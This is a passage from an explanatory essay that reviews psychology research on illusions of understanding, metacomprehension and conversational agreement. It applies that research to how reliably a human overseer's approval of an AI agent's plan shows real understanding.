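If a changed answer means the respondent had originally misunderstood, respondents didn't ask for help in at least 29 of the 35 misunderstandings (83%). This figure is rough because people change some answers for no particular reason, as they did on 6% of the questions when nobody explained anything. Also, on 73 of the 165 questions, the interviewer explained the definition before the respondent had a chance to ask.

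People have little reason to ask about a word they already know. Listeners notice when they don't know a word like "isosceles", but when they hear "furniture" they immediately think of some furniture, and the question makes complete sense to them. They would see a need to ask only if they suspected that the speaker meant something else by "furniture", and nothing in the question suggests this.

The same thing could easily happen with the nightly clean-up job. When the agent proposes to "switch off" the job, the overseer may take this to mean skipping tonight's run, while the agent means disabling the job until someone turns it back on. The overseer then sincerely approves a clear and sensible plan that is different from the agent's.

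Better wording would prevent some of these mistakes, but probably not all. The official definition of household furniture has 26 parts, and together the respondents misunderstood 23 of them. A question that clarified all 23 would be too long to follow.

### How similar is an overseer?

| Setting | Stress | What the listener had at stake | Wording | Who was asking | Share of misunderstandings with no sign of trouble |
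|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police caution | High in custody, low at the job centre | A criminal case, or nothing at the job centre | Short but legalistic | Police, or researchers following police practice | At least 96% |
| Hospital discharge | High | Their own recovery | Medical instructions | Researchers, after staff had explained | About 80% |
| Trial consent | Varied | Their own or their child's treatment | Long forms | Trial staff | Unknown, because nearly everyone had agreed |
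| Survey interview | Low | Nothing | Everyday words | A stranger on the phone | Roughly 83% or more |

An overseer reading a message at a desk may not do much better than a suspect in a cell, despite being under less stress. The people at the job centre understood the caution no better than the suspects did, yet at least 22 of the 24 must have claimed to understand it fully, since only two people in the whole study did not. They were in no trouble and could have said that the caution made no sense.

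An AI agent can also write more simply than most hospitals. Russell, Jacobson and Pavlic (2024), in *Improving Patient Understanding of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, note that discharge instructions are often at least four school grades above the recommended sixth-grade level, and Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, put consent forms at an eleventh-grade level. But people misunderstood even the survey questions about bedrooms and sofas. Suspects and patients may also agree out of deference to the person asking, whereas an overseer is in charge. But the survey respondents had little reason to defer to anybody, and they rarely asked for help either.

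So the overseer is most like the survey respondent, who calmly reads familiar words in the wrong sense, and is also much like a person reading a consent form at home. In *Understanding Informed Consent*, Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026) gave 275 Romanian adults an online description of a minor medical procedure, followed by eight multiple-choice questions. They did well, averaging 6.8 out of 8. They also had some idea of how well they had done, since their ratings of their own understanding correlated at .35 with their scores. This is much higher than the .07 correlation between the students' yeses and their exam results, perhaps because a five-point rating lets someone be slightly unsure.

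However, the conditions were favourable. Most of the readers had degrees, and the researchers removed 22 people who failed an attention check. An overseer who had already handled dozens of requests that morning might well have failed it too. The results also don't show how many of the low scorers rated their understanding highly, which is needed to estimate P(yes given not understood).

Tănase and colleagues also asked people whether they would sign the form. Those who would sign scored no better than those who would not or those who said it depended, and the answer accounted for only about 0.5% of the variation in scores. This is unsurprising, because people decide whether to have a procedure for many reasons, and someone who understands the risks may refuse because of them. In the overseer's reply, "makes sense" is like the rating and "go ahead" is like the signature. If the comparison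 holds, an agent that receives only "go ahead" has learned almost nothing about whether the overseer understood.

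## Why do people overrate how well they can explain how something works?

An overseer can overrate how well they understand the nightly clean-up job before the agent tells them anything about it. After seeing the job's name on a status page every morning for two years, they may feel that they know how it works. But when a new colleague asks how it decides which records to delete, they find that they have no idea.

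People overrate how well they can explain how something works until they try, which psychologists call the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale University described it in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). It is a likely reason that listeners sincerely say they understand something when they don't.

### Rating a zipper twice

Rozenblit and Keil's procedure went like this:

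1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale by looking at examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding of a device.
2. They rated how well they understood how each of 48 things works, such as a zipper or a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of these things, then rated their understanding of the four again.
4. They answered a diagnostic question about each one, which they could get right only if they knew the mechanism, and gave another rating.
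5. They read a short expert explanation and, in the light of it, rated how well they had understood the thing beforehand.
6. They rated how well they understood it now.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) later repeated the procedure in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*. For the diagnostic question, they asked how pulling the handle of a manual air pump gets air into the chamber, which is hard to answer by bluffing.

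People rated their understanding of how something works lower after trying to explain it. In two of the original experiments, the drop was about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49), a figure Gaviria and Corredor (2024) used in *Understanding, fast and shallow* to plan their own study. More recently, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, asked 242 adults to explain how a zipper works and how a toilet flushes. The participants' average rating of their understanding fell from 4.22 before explaining to 3.82 afterwards.

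These people didn't consider themselves experts. They rated themselves near the middle of the scale, and trying to explain lowered their ratings by less than half a point.

The drop also depends on the kind of knowledge. Rozenblit and Keil found little or no drop when people rated their knowledge of facts such as the capitals of countries, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. In another experiment, Körner and colleagues had some of their 163 participants explain devices, including a sewing machine, and others explain procedures, including tying a tie and driving from Bamberg to Nuremberg. Only the ratings for devices fell significantly.

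People probably overrate their explanations because they rarely test them. Anyone who has driven to Nuremberg knows whether they got there, but few people have ever had to explain a zipper. It is also unclear when such an explanation is finished. It could stop at "the slider pushes the teeth together" or go on to why the teeth then stay together. An overseer who has restarted the clean-up job a dozen times can probably judge quite well whether they know how to restart it, but less well whether they know how it picks the records, because they have never had to explain that.

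### What it does and how it works

When someone asks you to rate how well you understand how a zipper works, you might think about what it is for and how to use it. If you then have to write about the slider and the teeth, your second rating could be lower just because this is a harder question than the one you had in mind.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this on 83 undergraduates, who rated their understanding of 15 objects and then explained how a zipper and a manual air pump work. One group followed the original instructions, which asked how well they understood each object. The other group rated how deeply they understood its physical and mechanical workings. After explaining the objects, the second group lowered their ratings less than the first, by about 0.6 of a standard deviation, and their ratings for the air pump didn't drop. The combined analysis seems to count most students twice,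 once for each object, which would make the result look more certain than it is. But the difference between the groups was also significant for each object separately.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz also suspected that the later ratings were too low, because people might know more than they manage to write down. Before explaining an object, some students named similar objects and compared them with it, which should have brought to mind the important relations between its parts. Their explanations were still shallow, and their ratings dropped more than those of students who had only described what the object looks like.

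In *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, Zemla and Corral (2024) looked only at the first rating. They asked 329 students how well they understood how 41 devices work. Half the students saw a picture of each whole device, and the others saw a picture of it with its parts exposed, such as a stapler in six pieces or a car with its bonnet up. The average rating was 5.37 with the whole device and 4.22 with the parts exposed, and showing the parts lowered the average for 40 of the 41 devices.

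That is a big difference, but the pictures may have given students new information as well as changing how they read the question. A student who has never seen the inside of a stapler learns from the picture that it has parts they can't name, so it is reasonable for them to lower their rating.

Zemla and Corral ran a second experiment, with 381 students and no pictures. Between ratings, one group judged whether statements about mechanisms were true, such as "Scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound." Another group judged statements about purposes, such as that people use alarm clocks to wake up on time. None of the statements were about the 41 devices. The average rating was 4.84 in the first group, 5.10 in the second, and 5.11 among students who saw no statements. This suggests that people think about purpose by default, though the effect is less than a quarter as large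 as the one with pictures. The statements about mechanisms were also harder to judge, and a series of hard questions might make anyone feel less knowledgeable.

Other evidence suggests that this confusion is only part of the cause. Earthquakes and tides have no purpose to confuse with their mechanism, yet Rozenblit and Keil found the illusion for natural phenomena too. It was a little smaller than for devices, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers and colleagues (2023) told people before both ratings that understanding meant being able to say how each step causes the next. People's ratings of how well they understood the device they explained still fell, from 3.47 to 3.11.

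The distinction matters for an overseer anyway, because an agent's message usually gives a purpose. "The job would delete records still needed for an audit" gives a reason to switch the job off but almost no information about how it works. Zemla and Corral describe an earlier experiment in which people rated their understanding of political policies. Those who then explained how a policy works lowered their ratings, but those who listed reasons for the policy did not. If this holds for databases, an overseer could repeat the agent's reason, feel as sure as before, and not notice that they don't know what else the job deletes.

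### Knowing a subject in outline

Keil and others propose a broader explanation, which is that people have rough theories of how the world works, good enough to identify what sort of thing they are dealing with, and mistake this rough knowledge for detailed knowledge. Someone who knows which natural disasters are linked to climate change may assume they could also explain what greenhouse gases do to infrared light.

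In an experiment by Lawson that Zemla and Corral recount, most people could not correctly draw or pick out where the pedals, chain and frame of a bicycle go, and many experts could not either. These errors are more convincing evidence than a fall in ratings, because a bicycle with its chain in the wrong place is plainly wrong. A rough outline is good enough for most purposes, since you can ride a bicycle and notice that the chain has come off without being able to draw one.

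Education doesn't necessarily help. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. They take this to mean that rough theories cannot be the only cause, because what people have studied also affects how much they overrate themselves. Perhaps graduates remember having understood a topic much more clearly than they remember the topic itself. A company would naturally choose a database engineer to oversee an agent that manages databases, but if the finding carries over, databases are what the engineer is most likely to overestimate their ability to explain.

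The evidence for one version of this account is weak. Alter, Oppenheimer and Zemla proposed in 2010 that the illusion comes from thinking abstractly, in terms of the big picture, and reported several experiments in which people in an abstract frame of mind showed more of it. Körner and colleagues examined the p-values from those experiments. A real effect should produce more very small p-values than p-values just under the 5% threshold, but these experiments did not. Körner and colleagues also measured abstract thinking in two of their own studies, with 202 and 242 people, and found no reliable link with the illusion. These results don't count against Keil's account, because a person can think concretely and still know only roughly how a zipper works.

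### What people feel they should know

People may also overrate their knowledge of things they think they ought to know. In earlier work, Gaviria and Corredor found that the illusion was larger for social and historical topics that people considered more desirable to understand. When they tested this again with 255 college students, using events from the students' national history, social desirability had no direct effect. These results conflict, so it is unclear whether being expected to understand the systems they oversee inflates overseers' confidence.

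The same experiment tested whether mental load strengthens the illusion. Some students had to remember patterns of dots and syllables under time pressure while they rated their understanding. This had no direct effect either. In an exploratory analysis, the students who did worse on the memory tasks showed more of the illusion. An overseer with forty requests waiting might be similarly affected, but researchers who search their data after the main test finds no effect will often find some pattern by chance, so this result needs a new experiment to confirm it.

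Slightly better evidence suggests that some people are less prone to the illusion. Psychologists use puzzles to measure people's habit of checking their first answer. For example, if soup and crackers cost $4.50 together, and the soup costs $4 more than the crackers, how much do the crackers cost? Most people first think of 50 cents, but the answer is 25. Gaviria and Corredor and an earlier study of commercial products both found a smaller illusion among more analytical thinkers. People who did well on such puzzles also rated their understanding lower in Zemla and Corral's first experiment, but not in their second.

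### Borrowing confidence from experts

People also treat other people's knowledge as partly their own, which psychologists call the *community of knowledge* effect. Zemla and Corral summarise research in which people believed they understood a phenomenon better after hearing that scientists understood it, even though this taught them nothing about the phenomenon. People also rate their understanding higher when they have internet access. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that being able to ask an AI may have the same effect.

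This is sensible in some ways, because nobody can understand everything they rely on, and a person who knows whom to ask can get an explanation when they need one. A company can be said to understand its clean-up job if the engineer who wrote it does. But the agent is asking whether the overseer understands it, and the overseer has about a minute and probably won't phone the engineer. Knowing that the documentation is two clicks away may feel to the overseer a lot like knowing what it says.

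A little exposure can have the same effect. In another experiment that Zemla and Corral describe, people who watched a video of a pilot landing a plane became more confident that they could land one safely. A professional pilot called the video "100% useless". An overseer who has watched an agent handle the clean-up job smoothly for months is in a somewhat similar position to those viewers.

These experiments show what raises people's ratings, but they provide little evidence of how inaccurate those ratings were to begin with. The standard procedure has a similar weakness.

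### Does the drop reveal a gap?

The usual reading of Rozenblit and Keil's result is that people lower their rating of how well they understand a zipper because, when they try to explain it, they find a step they can't fill in. If so, trying to explain a zipper should not change their rating for helicopters.

Meyers and colleagues asked 240 people, recruited online, to rate their understanding of six devices and explain one of them. Then, unlike in the standard procedure, everyone rated all six again. People lowered their ratings of both the device they had explained and the other five. How far those five ratings fell did not depend on how similar each device seemed to the one explained.

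A second experiment added a control group, who copied out a dull description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. A third experiment covered natural phenomena and economic questions as well as devices. The table shows how many points the average rating fell on the seven-point scale.

| Experiment | The item people explained | Items they did not explain | All items, after copying the paragraph |
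|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.54 | No control group |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

About half of the drop in ratings for the explained device in the second experiment apparently came from rating the same thing twice. Subtracting that effect leaves a drop of 0.17 of a point for the device people explained and 0.25 for the devices they didn't. In the third experiment, the same subtraction leaves 0.06 and 0.27. If people were mainly finding particular gaps in their understanding, the drop should be larger for the device they explained.

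More people finished the control task than the explanation task, which suggests that some gave up when they had to explain something. The people who stayed may differ from those who left. Meyers and colleagues point out that the effects were smaller in the third experiment, where this gap in completion was greater, so dropouts probably don't account for the result.

Trying to explain something, then, seems to make people doubt their understanding in general. Their first ratings may still have been too high. Someone who felt sure about zippers, and turned out to know little about them, has learned that the feeling is unreliable, so it is reasonable for them to doubt their understanding of helicopters too if they feel equally sure about those. But we can't use the size of the drop to measure how much anyone overrated their knowledge of zippers, and people might lower a rating that was accurate.

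Someone else has to judge people's explanations to establish whether they overrated themselves. Körner and colleagues had five trained students do this, using the same seven-point scale as the participants. The 242 adults had rated themselves 4.22 on average before explaining and 3.82 afterwards, while the judges gave them an average of 2.92. By the judges' standard, participants had initially overrated themselves by 1.3 points, and trying to explain reduced that gap by less than a third.

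In an earlier study with the same two devices, however, the judges gave 202 participants slightly higher marks than the participants had first given themselves. Nearly all were university students, and the best performers could win a voucher, so they may have written more, and judges can only mark what is written. The difference between the two studies shows how much the apparent size of the illusion depends on who is explaining and how hard they try. Subtracting any one figure from an overseer's confidence would therefore be rash.

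### Does authority make it worse?

Overseers have the power to say no, and power is known to make people overconfident in other ways. For example, people who feel powerful are more willing to bet on their ability to answer very hard questions they haven't seen yet. Körner and colleagues ran three studies, with 607 participants in total, to test whether power also strengthens the illusion of explanatory depth.

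In the first study, participants imagined either having power, by choosing a flatmate for their large apartment, or lacking it, by badly needing a room in an unattractive one. They then rated their understanding of devices or procedures and explained them. Among those who explained devices, ratings fell by 0.51 of a point in the powerful group and 0.20 in the powerless group. This difference was only just significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded people who had not taken the task seriously.

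In the second study, participants imagined either hiring for a student consultancy or applying for a job there. The recruiters felt far more powerful than the applicants, but this time their ratings fell slightly less (0.20 against 0.31), a difference that could easily be chance. The third study measured how powerful people generally felt and found no link with the illusion.

Pooling all three studies gives a correlation of .07 between power and the illusion, with a 95% interval from −.01 to .16. Any effect is therefore probably small, at least for the kinds of power in these studies. Imagining that you are choosing a flatmate is quite different from being responsible for a company's databases. A real overseer might be more careful because mistakes have consequences, or less careful because nobody checks their approvals.

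Another result from the first study could matter for overseers. When the judges marked explanations of *procedures*, such as cooking pasta, the powerful participants had overrated themselves (4.43 against the judges' 3.88), while the others had hardly done so (4.24 against 4.20). Körner and colleagues treat this as ordinary overconfidence, which they distinguish from the illusion. The comparison was exploratory, but it is a reason not to conclude that authority is harmless.

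Feeling powerful made little difference to the illusion. People who felt powerful and people who did not both lowered their ratings of their own understanding after trying to explain. A senior overseer's confidence about how the clean-up job works therefore deserves about as much skepticism as a junior's, unless the senior overseer has had to explain or repair it.

### Familiar systems and new explanations

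These findings concern knowledge that people already had, or thought they had. No one explained zippers to the participants before they gave their first rating. The illusion therefore applies most directly to an overseer's prior knowledge, and less directly to what they learn from the agent's message.

What the overseer already knows, or thinks they know, matters a great deal because the agent's message is short and leaves them to fill in most of the context. When the agent says it wants to switch off the clean-up job, it relies on the overseer to know what the job does every night. An overseer who wrongly feels they know this has no reason to ask. They may understand every word of the message and still approve a mistake, because the message didn't mention that the job also removes customer data the company has promised to delete.

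The risk is probably greatest with familiar systems. An overseer who has never heard of a job will expect to need an explanation, but one who sees it every morning is more likely to overrate their understanding, like the people who ride bicycles but can't draw one. An agent that shortens its explanations for experienced overseers because it assumes they know the system may leave out just what they need.

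Only the last step of Rozenblit and Keil's procedure resembles the overseer saying "makes sense". After reading an expert explanation of the zipper, participants rate how well they now understand it. They are not asked to explain the zipper again, so a high rating could reflect what they just learned or the same illusion as before.

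## Can people tell whether they have followed an explanation?

Someone who reads an expert explanation of a zipper and then says they understand zippers may well be right. To find out, researchers have to test people on what they have just read. Psychologists have done this since the 1980s, mostly with the same simple experiment:

1. A participant reads several short texts on different topics.
2. They rate how well they understood each text, or predict their score in a test on it.
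3. They take a test on each text.
4. The researchers correlate that person's ratings with their scores.

This correlation is the person's *metacomprehension accuracy*, or how closely their comprehension ratings follow their test results. The correlations from the tutoring sessions compared students with one another, so a few confident or clever students could affect them. Here, each correlation uses one person's ratings and results for different texts.

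The correlation between how well people think they have understood a text and how well they actually have usually averages about .25 to .27, according to Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) in *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval*.

### Five texts

Suppose a reader predicts their scores out of ten on five texts, then takes the tests:

| Text | Predicted score | Actual score |
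|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes | 9 | 6 |
| Inflation | 8 | 9 |
| Vaccines | 8 | 4 |
| Tides | 7 | 6 |
| Glaciers | 5 | 5 |

Researchers often use a correlation called gamma, which looks at every pair of texts and asks whether the one with the higher prediction also got the higher score. Five texts make ten pairs. Two pairs don't count because of ties: inflation and vaccines have the same prediction, and volcanoes and tides have the same score. The reader put five of the other eight pairs in the right order and three in the wrong order:

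gamma = (5 − 3) / (5 + 3) = .25

Someone guessing at random would get about four of the eight right, which gives a gamma of 0, so this typical reader did only slightly better than chance. With time to reread one text, the reader would probably choose the one on glaciers, but they did worst on the one on vaccines, where they had expected to do well.

The reader is also overconfident, since their predictions average 7.4 and their scores average 6.0. *Benefits from sketching for improving comprehension monitoring from illustrated texts* measures overconfidence by subtracting test performance from people's judgements of their understanding. Overconfidence is a separate problem from the low correlation. If the reader lowered every prediction by 1.4 points, they would no longer be overconfident on average, but gamma would still be .25.

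Overconfidence depends on the reader and the task. Zagato, Pizzigallo and colleagues (2026), in *How sure am I?*, tested 407 Italian pupils and found that those in primary school overestimated themselves on factual texts and on questions that required an inference. Overseers who know they tend to be overconfident could be more careful with every request. A low correlation between confidence and comprehension is harder to correct for, because an overseer with time to query only one request in five will often query the wrong one.

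The correlation can also be lower than .25. In *Conceptual Overlap Among Texts Impedes Comprehension Monitoring*, Hildenbrand, Sarmento and colleagues (2024) note that some experiments have found almost no correlation, and they suspected this was because the texts were too alike. They randomly assigned people to read texts with more or less overlap in topic, and found that more overlap made it harder for readers to tell which texts they had understood. This suggests that an overseer whose forty requests all concern the same databases will have trouble telling which ones they have understood.

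Britain's National Health Service asks volunteers how well they understand draft leaflets and revises the leaflets based on their ratings. Chadwick, Davies and Costain gave 175 UK adults ten health texts of about 300 words and asked how much of each they felt they understood, from "none of it" to "all of it". One text explained that people get aspergillosis, usually a lung condition, by inhaling mould from places such as soil and compost. Readers then had to choose which of four workers was most likely to be exposed to the mould. The text never mentions gardeners, so readers had to infer that the gardener was the right answer. Overall, people's ratings were only a weak guide to how well they answered the questions.

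### Contradictions in plain sight

A low test score might only mean that the reader understood a text and then forgot it. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) largely avoided this problem by putting a contradiction in the text and leaving the text in front of the reader.

In one pilot study, 24 students read a 1,600-word introduction to a topic in visual perception. The last highlighted passage contradicted what the earlier text implied, yet 92% of the students were fairly or very certain that they understood it. In a second pilot, the researchers tried to make confusion easier to admit by telling students that some versions of the text were hard to understand. This time 95% were confident about the last passage, and none of them said in an interview afterwards that they had noticed the contradiction.

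For the main experiment, the researchers told 94 students to look for contradictions. They also made the contradictions more obvious by having the last two sentences of a text contradict each other directly. In a passage on politics, the second-to-last sentence reported unexplained swings in party loyalty and candidate preference, but the last suggested that confusion keeps citizens out of politics, "thus stabilizing political opinions."

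Each student read two texts that each contained a contradiction, making 188 readings in total. Students caught the contradiction in 122 of them. They rated their understanding as 3 or 4 out of 4 in 97 of those 122 readings (80%), and in 45 of the 66 where they missed it (68%). A high rating was therefore about 1.17 times as likely when a student had caught the contradiction as when they had missed it. Learning that a student gave a high rating would raise the probability that they had caught the contradiction from 65% to 68%.

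This ratio may be a little unfair to the students. Readers who find that a text contradicts itself have good reason to say they don't fully understand it, which would lower the ratings of the more careful readers.

The phrasing of the contradiction made a large difference. In some versions, the last sentence referred to "this stability" in people's opinions, as if the text had already mentioned it. Students missed 22 of these 94 contradictions, compared with 44 of 94 when the sentence presented the stability as new information. Glenberg and colleagues think a phrase like "this stability" makes readers look back for what it refers to, and they find the swings instead. When information seems new, readers just add it to what they already have.

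An agent might write that the clean-up job deletes old records, and that switching it off will therefore free up storage. This is backwards, because the records will pile up. But the overseer could easily accept the claim about storage as another fact about the plan.

Students also missed more contradictions when two introductory paragraphs came first (46 of 94, compared with 20 of 94 without them). The introductions seem to have given students more ways to make sense of the last sentence without comparing it with the one before, although background information can help people understand a message.

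Glenberg and colleagues suggest that the students felt confident because readers assume they understand until something goes wrong, such as meeting an unfamiliar technical term. This assumption takes almost no effort and is usually reasonable with familiar subjects. If they are right, when an overseer sincerely says that a message "makes sense", it may mean only that nothing in it made them stop.

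### Following a wrong explanation

An explanation can also be consistent, clear and false. In *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022) made two videos about force, each just over two minutes long, with the same narrator and animation style. One correctly explained that a force makes an object accelerate. The other taught that a moving object has force stored in it and stops when the force runs out. Many people already believe this because it fits everyday experiences, such as a bicycle slowing down when you stop pedalling.

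The researchers randomly assigned 149 trainee primary-school teachers, most of whom knew little physics, to watch one of the videos. Afterwards, the trainees rated statements such as "I understand what force means in physics" from 1 (totally agree) to 5 (totally disagree). Those who watched the false video averaged 1.66 and those who watched the correct one 1.71, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

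Their knowledge differed much more. On a scale from 0 to 1, belief in the misconceptions rose from 0.34 to 0.65 among those who watched the false video, and hardly changed among the others (0.33 to 0.35). Those who watched the correct video scored 0.63 for correct knowledge, compared with 0.50 for those who watched the false one.

In a sense, the trainees who watched the false video followed it well, since they learned what it taught. They understood what the narrator meant but were wrong about force. The rating scale also combined questions about whether the video was accurate and well made with questions about whether the viewer understood force. But an overseer also has to notice if the agent's reason is false, and the trainees' ratings did not indicate which video they had seen.

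### What people go by

People can't directly check how well they understand something. The National Research Council's *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994) suggests that the feeling of comprehension may be an inference from other signs, though it seems like a direct reading of what we know.

People judge whether they have understood a text partly by how easy it was to read. Ease is sometimes informative, because confusing explanations tend to be hard to read, but readers can also find a well-written text easy without being able to use what it says. Florida State University warns its teachers that the more fluently they explain something, the more their students may wrongly feel they have learned it. The university still advises teachers to be clear, and an agent likewise shouldn't write badly to keep its overseer alert.

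Familiarity can mislead people too. Glenberg, Sanocki and colleagues (1987), in *Enhancing Calibration of Comprehension*, concluded from three experiments that readers probably judge their understanding of a text by their general familiarity with the subject, instead of by what they learned from the text. An overseer who has worked with databases for years might therefore feel about equally sure of understanding every message that mentions one.

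Readers also judge their understanding by how much of the text they can remember. In Griffin, Wiley and Thiede's *The effects of comprehension-test expectancies on metacomprehension accuracy*, people who did not know what kind of test to expect gave ratings that predicted their memory for details better than their ability to draw inferences. They seem to have treated being able to repeat the text as understanding it. An overseer who can still repeat the agent's message word for word may feel that they understand it without having considered what happens to the old records while the job is off.

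### Knowing enough to ask

The weaker physics students rarely admitted confusion, perhaps because they knew too little to notice what they were missing. In *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough*, Miyake and Norman (1978) got this idea from a seminar on computer techniques, where the beginners it was meant for asked few questions and the experts asked many.

The study involved 60 students who knew nothing about computers. Half first spent 25 to 50 minutes learning three commands in a simple text editor. All the students then studied a different editor, using either an easy manual with concrete examples or a hard one written for experienced readers. The students said every thought and question aloud, and the experimenter never answered. The table shows the average number of questions they asked.

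| | Easy manual | Hard manual |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 20.9 | 16.2 |
| Students with some training | 6.5 | 19.1 |

The beginners with the hard manual asked fewer questions than those with the easy one, although they must have been more confused. They also turned back to earlier pages about twice as often, so they weren't just skimming.

The difference is less dramatic than the paper's title suggests, since sixteen questions is still a fair number. It became clearer when Miyake and Norman adjusted for how many questions each student had asked about the rules of an unfamiliar board game. On the adjusted scores, beginners asked about half as many questions with the hard manual as with the easy one. They had also been told to voice every question, an instruction that overseers don't receive.

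More knowledge does not always make people better judges of what they have understood. In Glenberg and Epstein's *Inexpert calibration of comprehension*, students who had taken varying numbers of courses in physics or music theory read 16 texts from both subjects. The more expertise they had in a subject, the less well their confidence matched their test results within that subject. Their confidence did match their results well when compared across the two subjects. Physics students could probably tell that they would do better on physics than on music, but knowing they were good at physics did not help them tell which of the eight physics texts they had misread.

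### Keywords after a delay

Researchers have tried to make people's ratings more accurate by giving them better cues. In the best-known experiment, by Thiede and colleagues in 2003, adults read all the texts first, then wrote a few keywords that captured the essence of each one, then rated their understanding. Engelen, Camp and colleagues (2018), in *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension*, report that this raised the average correlation from .27 to .70. This means readers put 85% of pairs of texts in the right order, up from about 64%. Writing summaries after a delay worked almost as well in two other experiments with college students, raising the correlation from .28 to .60 in one and from .21 to .64 in the other.

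The delay seems to help because people forget the wording of a text faster than its overall meaning. Immediately after reading, you can produce keywords by remembering the sentences. A few minutes later, you have to rely more on what you understood, so struggling to find keywords is some evidence that you didn't understand the text well.

Waiting before rating one's understanding isn't enough alone to make the rating accurate. Hausman and Kubik explain in *Delayed Metacomprehension Judgments Do Not Directly Improve Learning from Texts* (2023) that people asked for a rating often don't try to recall the material and instead go by whether the topic feels familiar. Having to write keywords makes it harder to rely on familiarity. A delay made ratings less accurate among the 70 Chinese students whom Xu and colleagues tested.

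Later work supports the benefit of writing something first, but most of it does not find a correlation as high as .70. In one experiment with sixth-graders, writing keywords after a delay raised the correlation to about .40. Engelen and colleagues used the same texts and tests with 255 Dutch sixth-graders and found no benefit from either keywords or summaries. The average correlation was only .10. The tests had just five questions per text and were not very reliable, which would hide some of any benefit, but the same was true of the earlier experiment.

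Across 26 comparisons of delayed keywords, summaries and several other techniques, the average correlation was .14 without a technique and .41 with one. By the same conversion as before, people put about 70% of pairs in the right order with a technique, up from 57% without. The .14 is lower than the usual .27, perhaps because these comparisons included only tests that required people to infer or apply something. An overseer who wrote keywords before rating their understanding might therefore expect a useful improvement, but should not count on repeating the result from 2003.

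Telling people in advance that the test will require inferences, and showing them sample questions, seems to work at least as well as keywords. This fits the finding that readers otherwise judge their understanding by what they can repeat. The method also needs no delay, so it would suit an overseer with a long queue.

Writing keywords or summaries after a delay helped people judge how well they had understood the texts, but it did not improve their understanding. An overseer who struggles to think of keywords for the clean-up plan still has to reread the message to understand it.

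The person explaining may not learn much from the keywords either. Engelen and colleagues showed 14 teachers the keywords their own pupils had written and asked how well each pupil had understood each text. Overall, the teachers' judgements did not correlate with the test results (−.02). When teachers judged keywords without knowing whose they were, the correlation was still low, at .23. A possible reason is that a list of keywords doesn't show how hard the pupil found it to write.

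## Why do people say yes when they know they are lost?

Most of the readers in these experiments did not know they had missed anything, but some listeners know they are lost and say yes anyway. They do this partly out of embarrassment and partly because a quick yes lets the conversation continue, while admitting they are lost makes work for both people.

*Pragmatics and Pedagogy* (Person, Kreuz and colleagues, 1995) includes an exchange from the Memphis tutoring sessions in which this may have happened. A student was working on an experiment about caffeine and humour. The tutor asked how many F scores it needed (an F score helps researchers judge whether a difference between groups could easily be due to chance), and the student correctly said three. But when the tutor asked what one of the scores would show, the student laughed and said, "I'm not sure."

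After some help, the tutor listed one score for caffeine and one for humour, and waited for the student to name the third. The student guessed "the scores" from caffeine and humour, but the answer was the interaction, which is how much the effect of caffeine depends on humour. The tutor supplied this answer and added "right", as if the student had said it. The student said "Um hmm". The tutor explained one more point and asked "Do you see what I'm saying?", and the student again said "Um hmm".

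The transcript doesn't show whether the student had followed. But the student had admitted ignorance a few turns earlier, so if the last "um hmm" was false, shyness can't be the whole explanation. The earlier question was also different, because a student who doesn't know what an F score tells you has to say so or make something up, whereas anyone can say yes to "Do you see what I'm saying?"

### Yes is the easy answer

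People often word a question so that it favours one answer, and the person replying tends to give that answer if they can. Sacks (1987), in *On the Preferences for Agreement and Contiguity in Sequences in Conversation*, called this a *preference for agreement*. In one of his examples, someone asks whether a place has a good cook. After a pause, the questioner adds, "Nothing special?" The other person says no, everybody takes turns. The questioner took the pause as a sign that a yes was not coming, and changed the question to one the other person could agree with.

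A tutor who hears a pause after "Do you see?" could make it easier to say no by adding "or not really?" But the tutors in Memphis sometimes worded their questions to favor a yes even more. One said, "so you understand that, right?", so the student would have had to contradict the tutor to admit confusion.

Disagreeing with someone takes longer than agreeing. In *Agreeing and Disagreeing with Assessments* (1984), Anita Pomerantz showed that people usually agree at once and in a few words. When they disagree, they tend to pause, say "well", agree with part of what they heard, and give reasons.

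Tutors do this too. One was teaching a seventh-grader a standard way to multiply out two brackets in algebra and asked, "Do you see how that works?" The student replied by showing a different method, which was wrong. The tutor said "Right", then called the student's method "one way to do it" and said that most people prefer the standard one. The student's reply was much more useful to the tutor than a yes, but the student may have left thinking that both methods work.

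In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks use "preference" to describe how people give answers in conversation, not what they want. Some answers come promptly, while others come late and after a preamble. A student may badly want to say no and still find yes easier to say. A no also invites the question "which part?", which a thoroughly lost student may not be able to answer.

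### How listeners ask for help

Conversation does give confused listeners a way to get help. *Repair* is the name for the ways in which speakers stop to fix trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. Schegloff and colleagues found that the opportunities for it come in a regular order:

1. The speaker can fix something before finishing their turn.
2. They can fix it just after finishing, before anyone else speaks.
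3. The listener can point out the trouble in the next turn.
4. The speaker can fix it after hearing the listener's reply.

In one recording, Annie asks Zebrach which ones are closed and which are open. Zebrach starts pointing out the shelters, and Annie explains that the question was about the roads. This is the fourth opportunity, and Annie could use it only because Zebrach's reply revealed the misunderstanding, which an "okay" would not have done.

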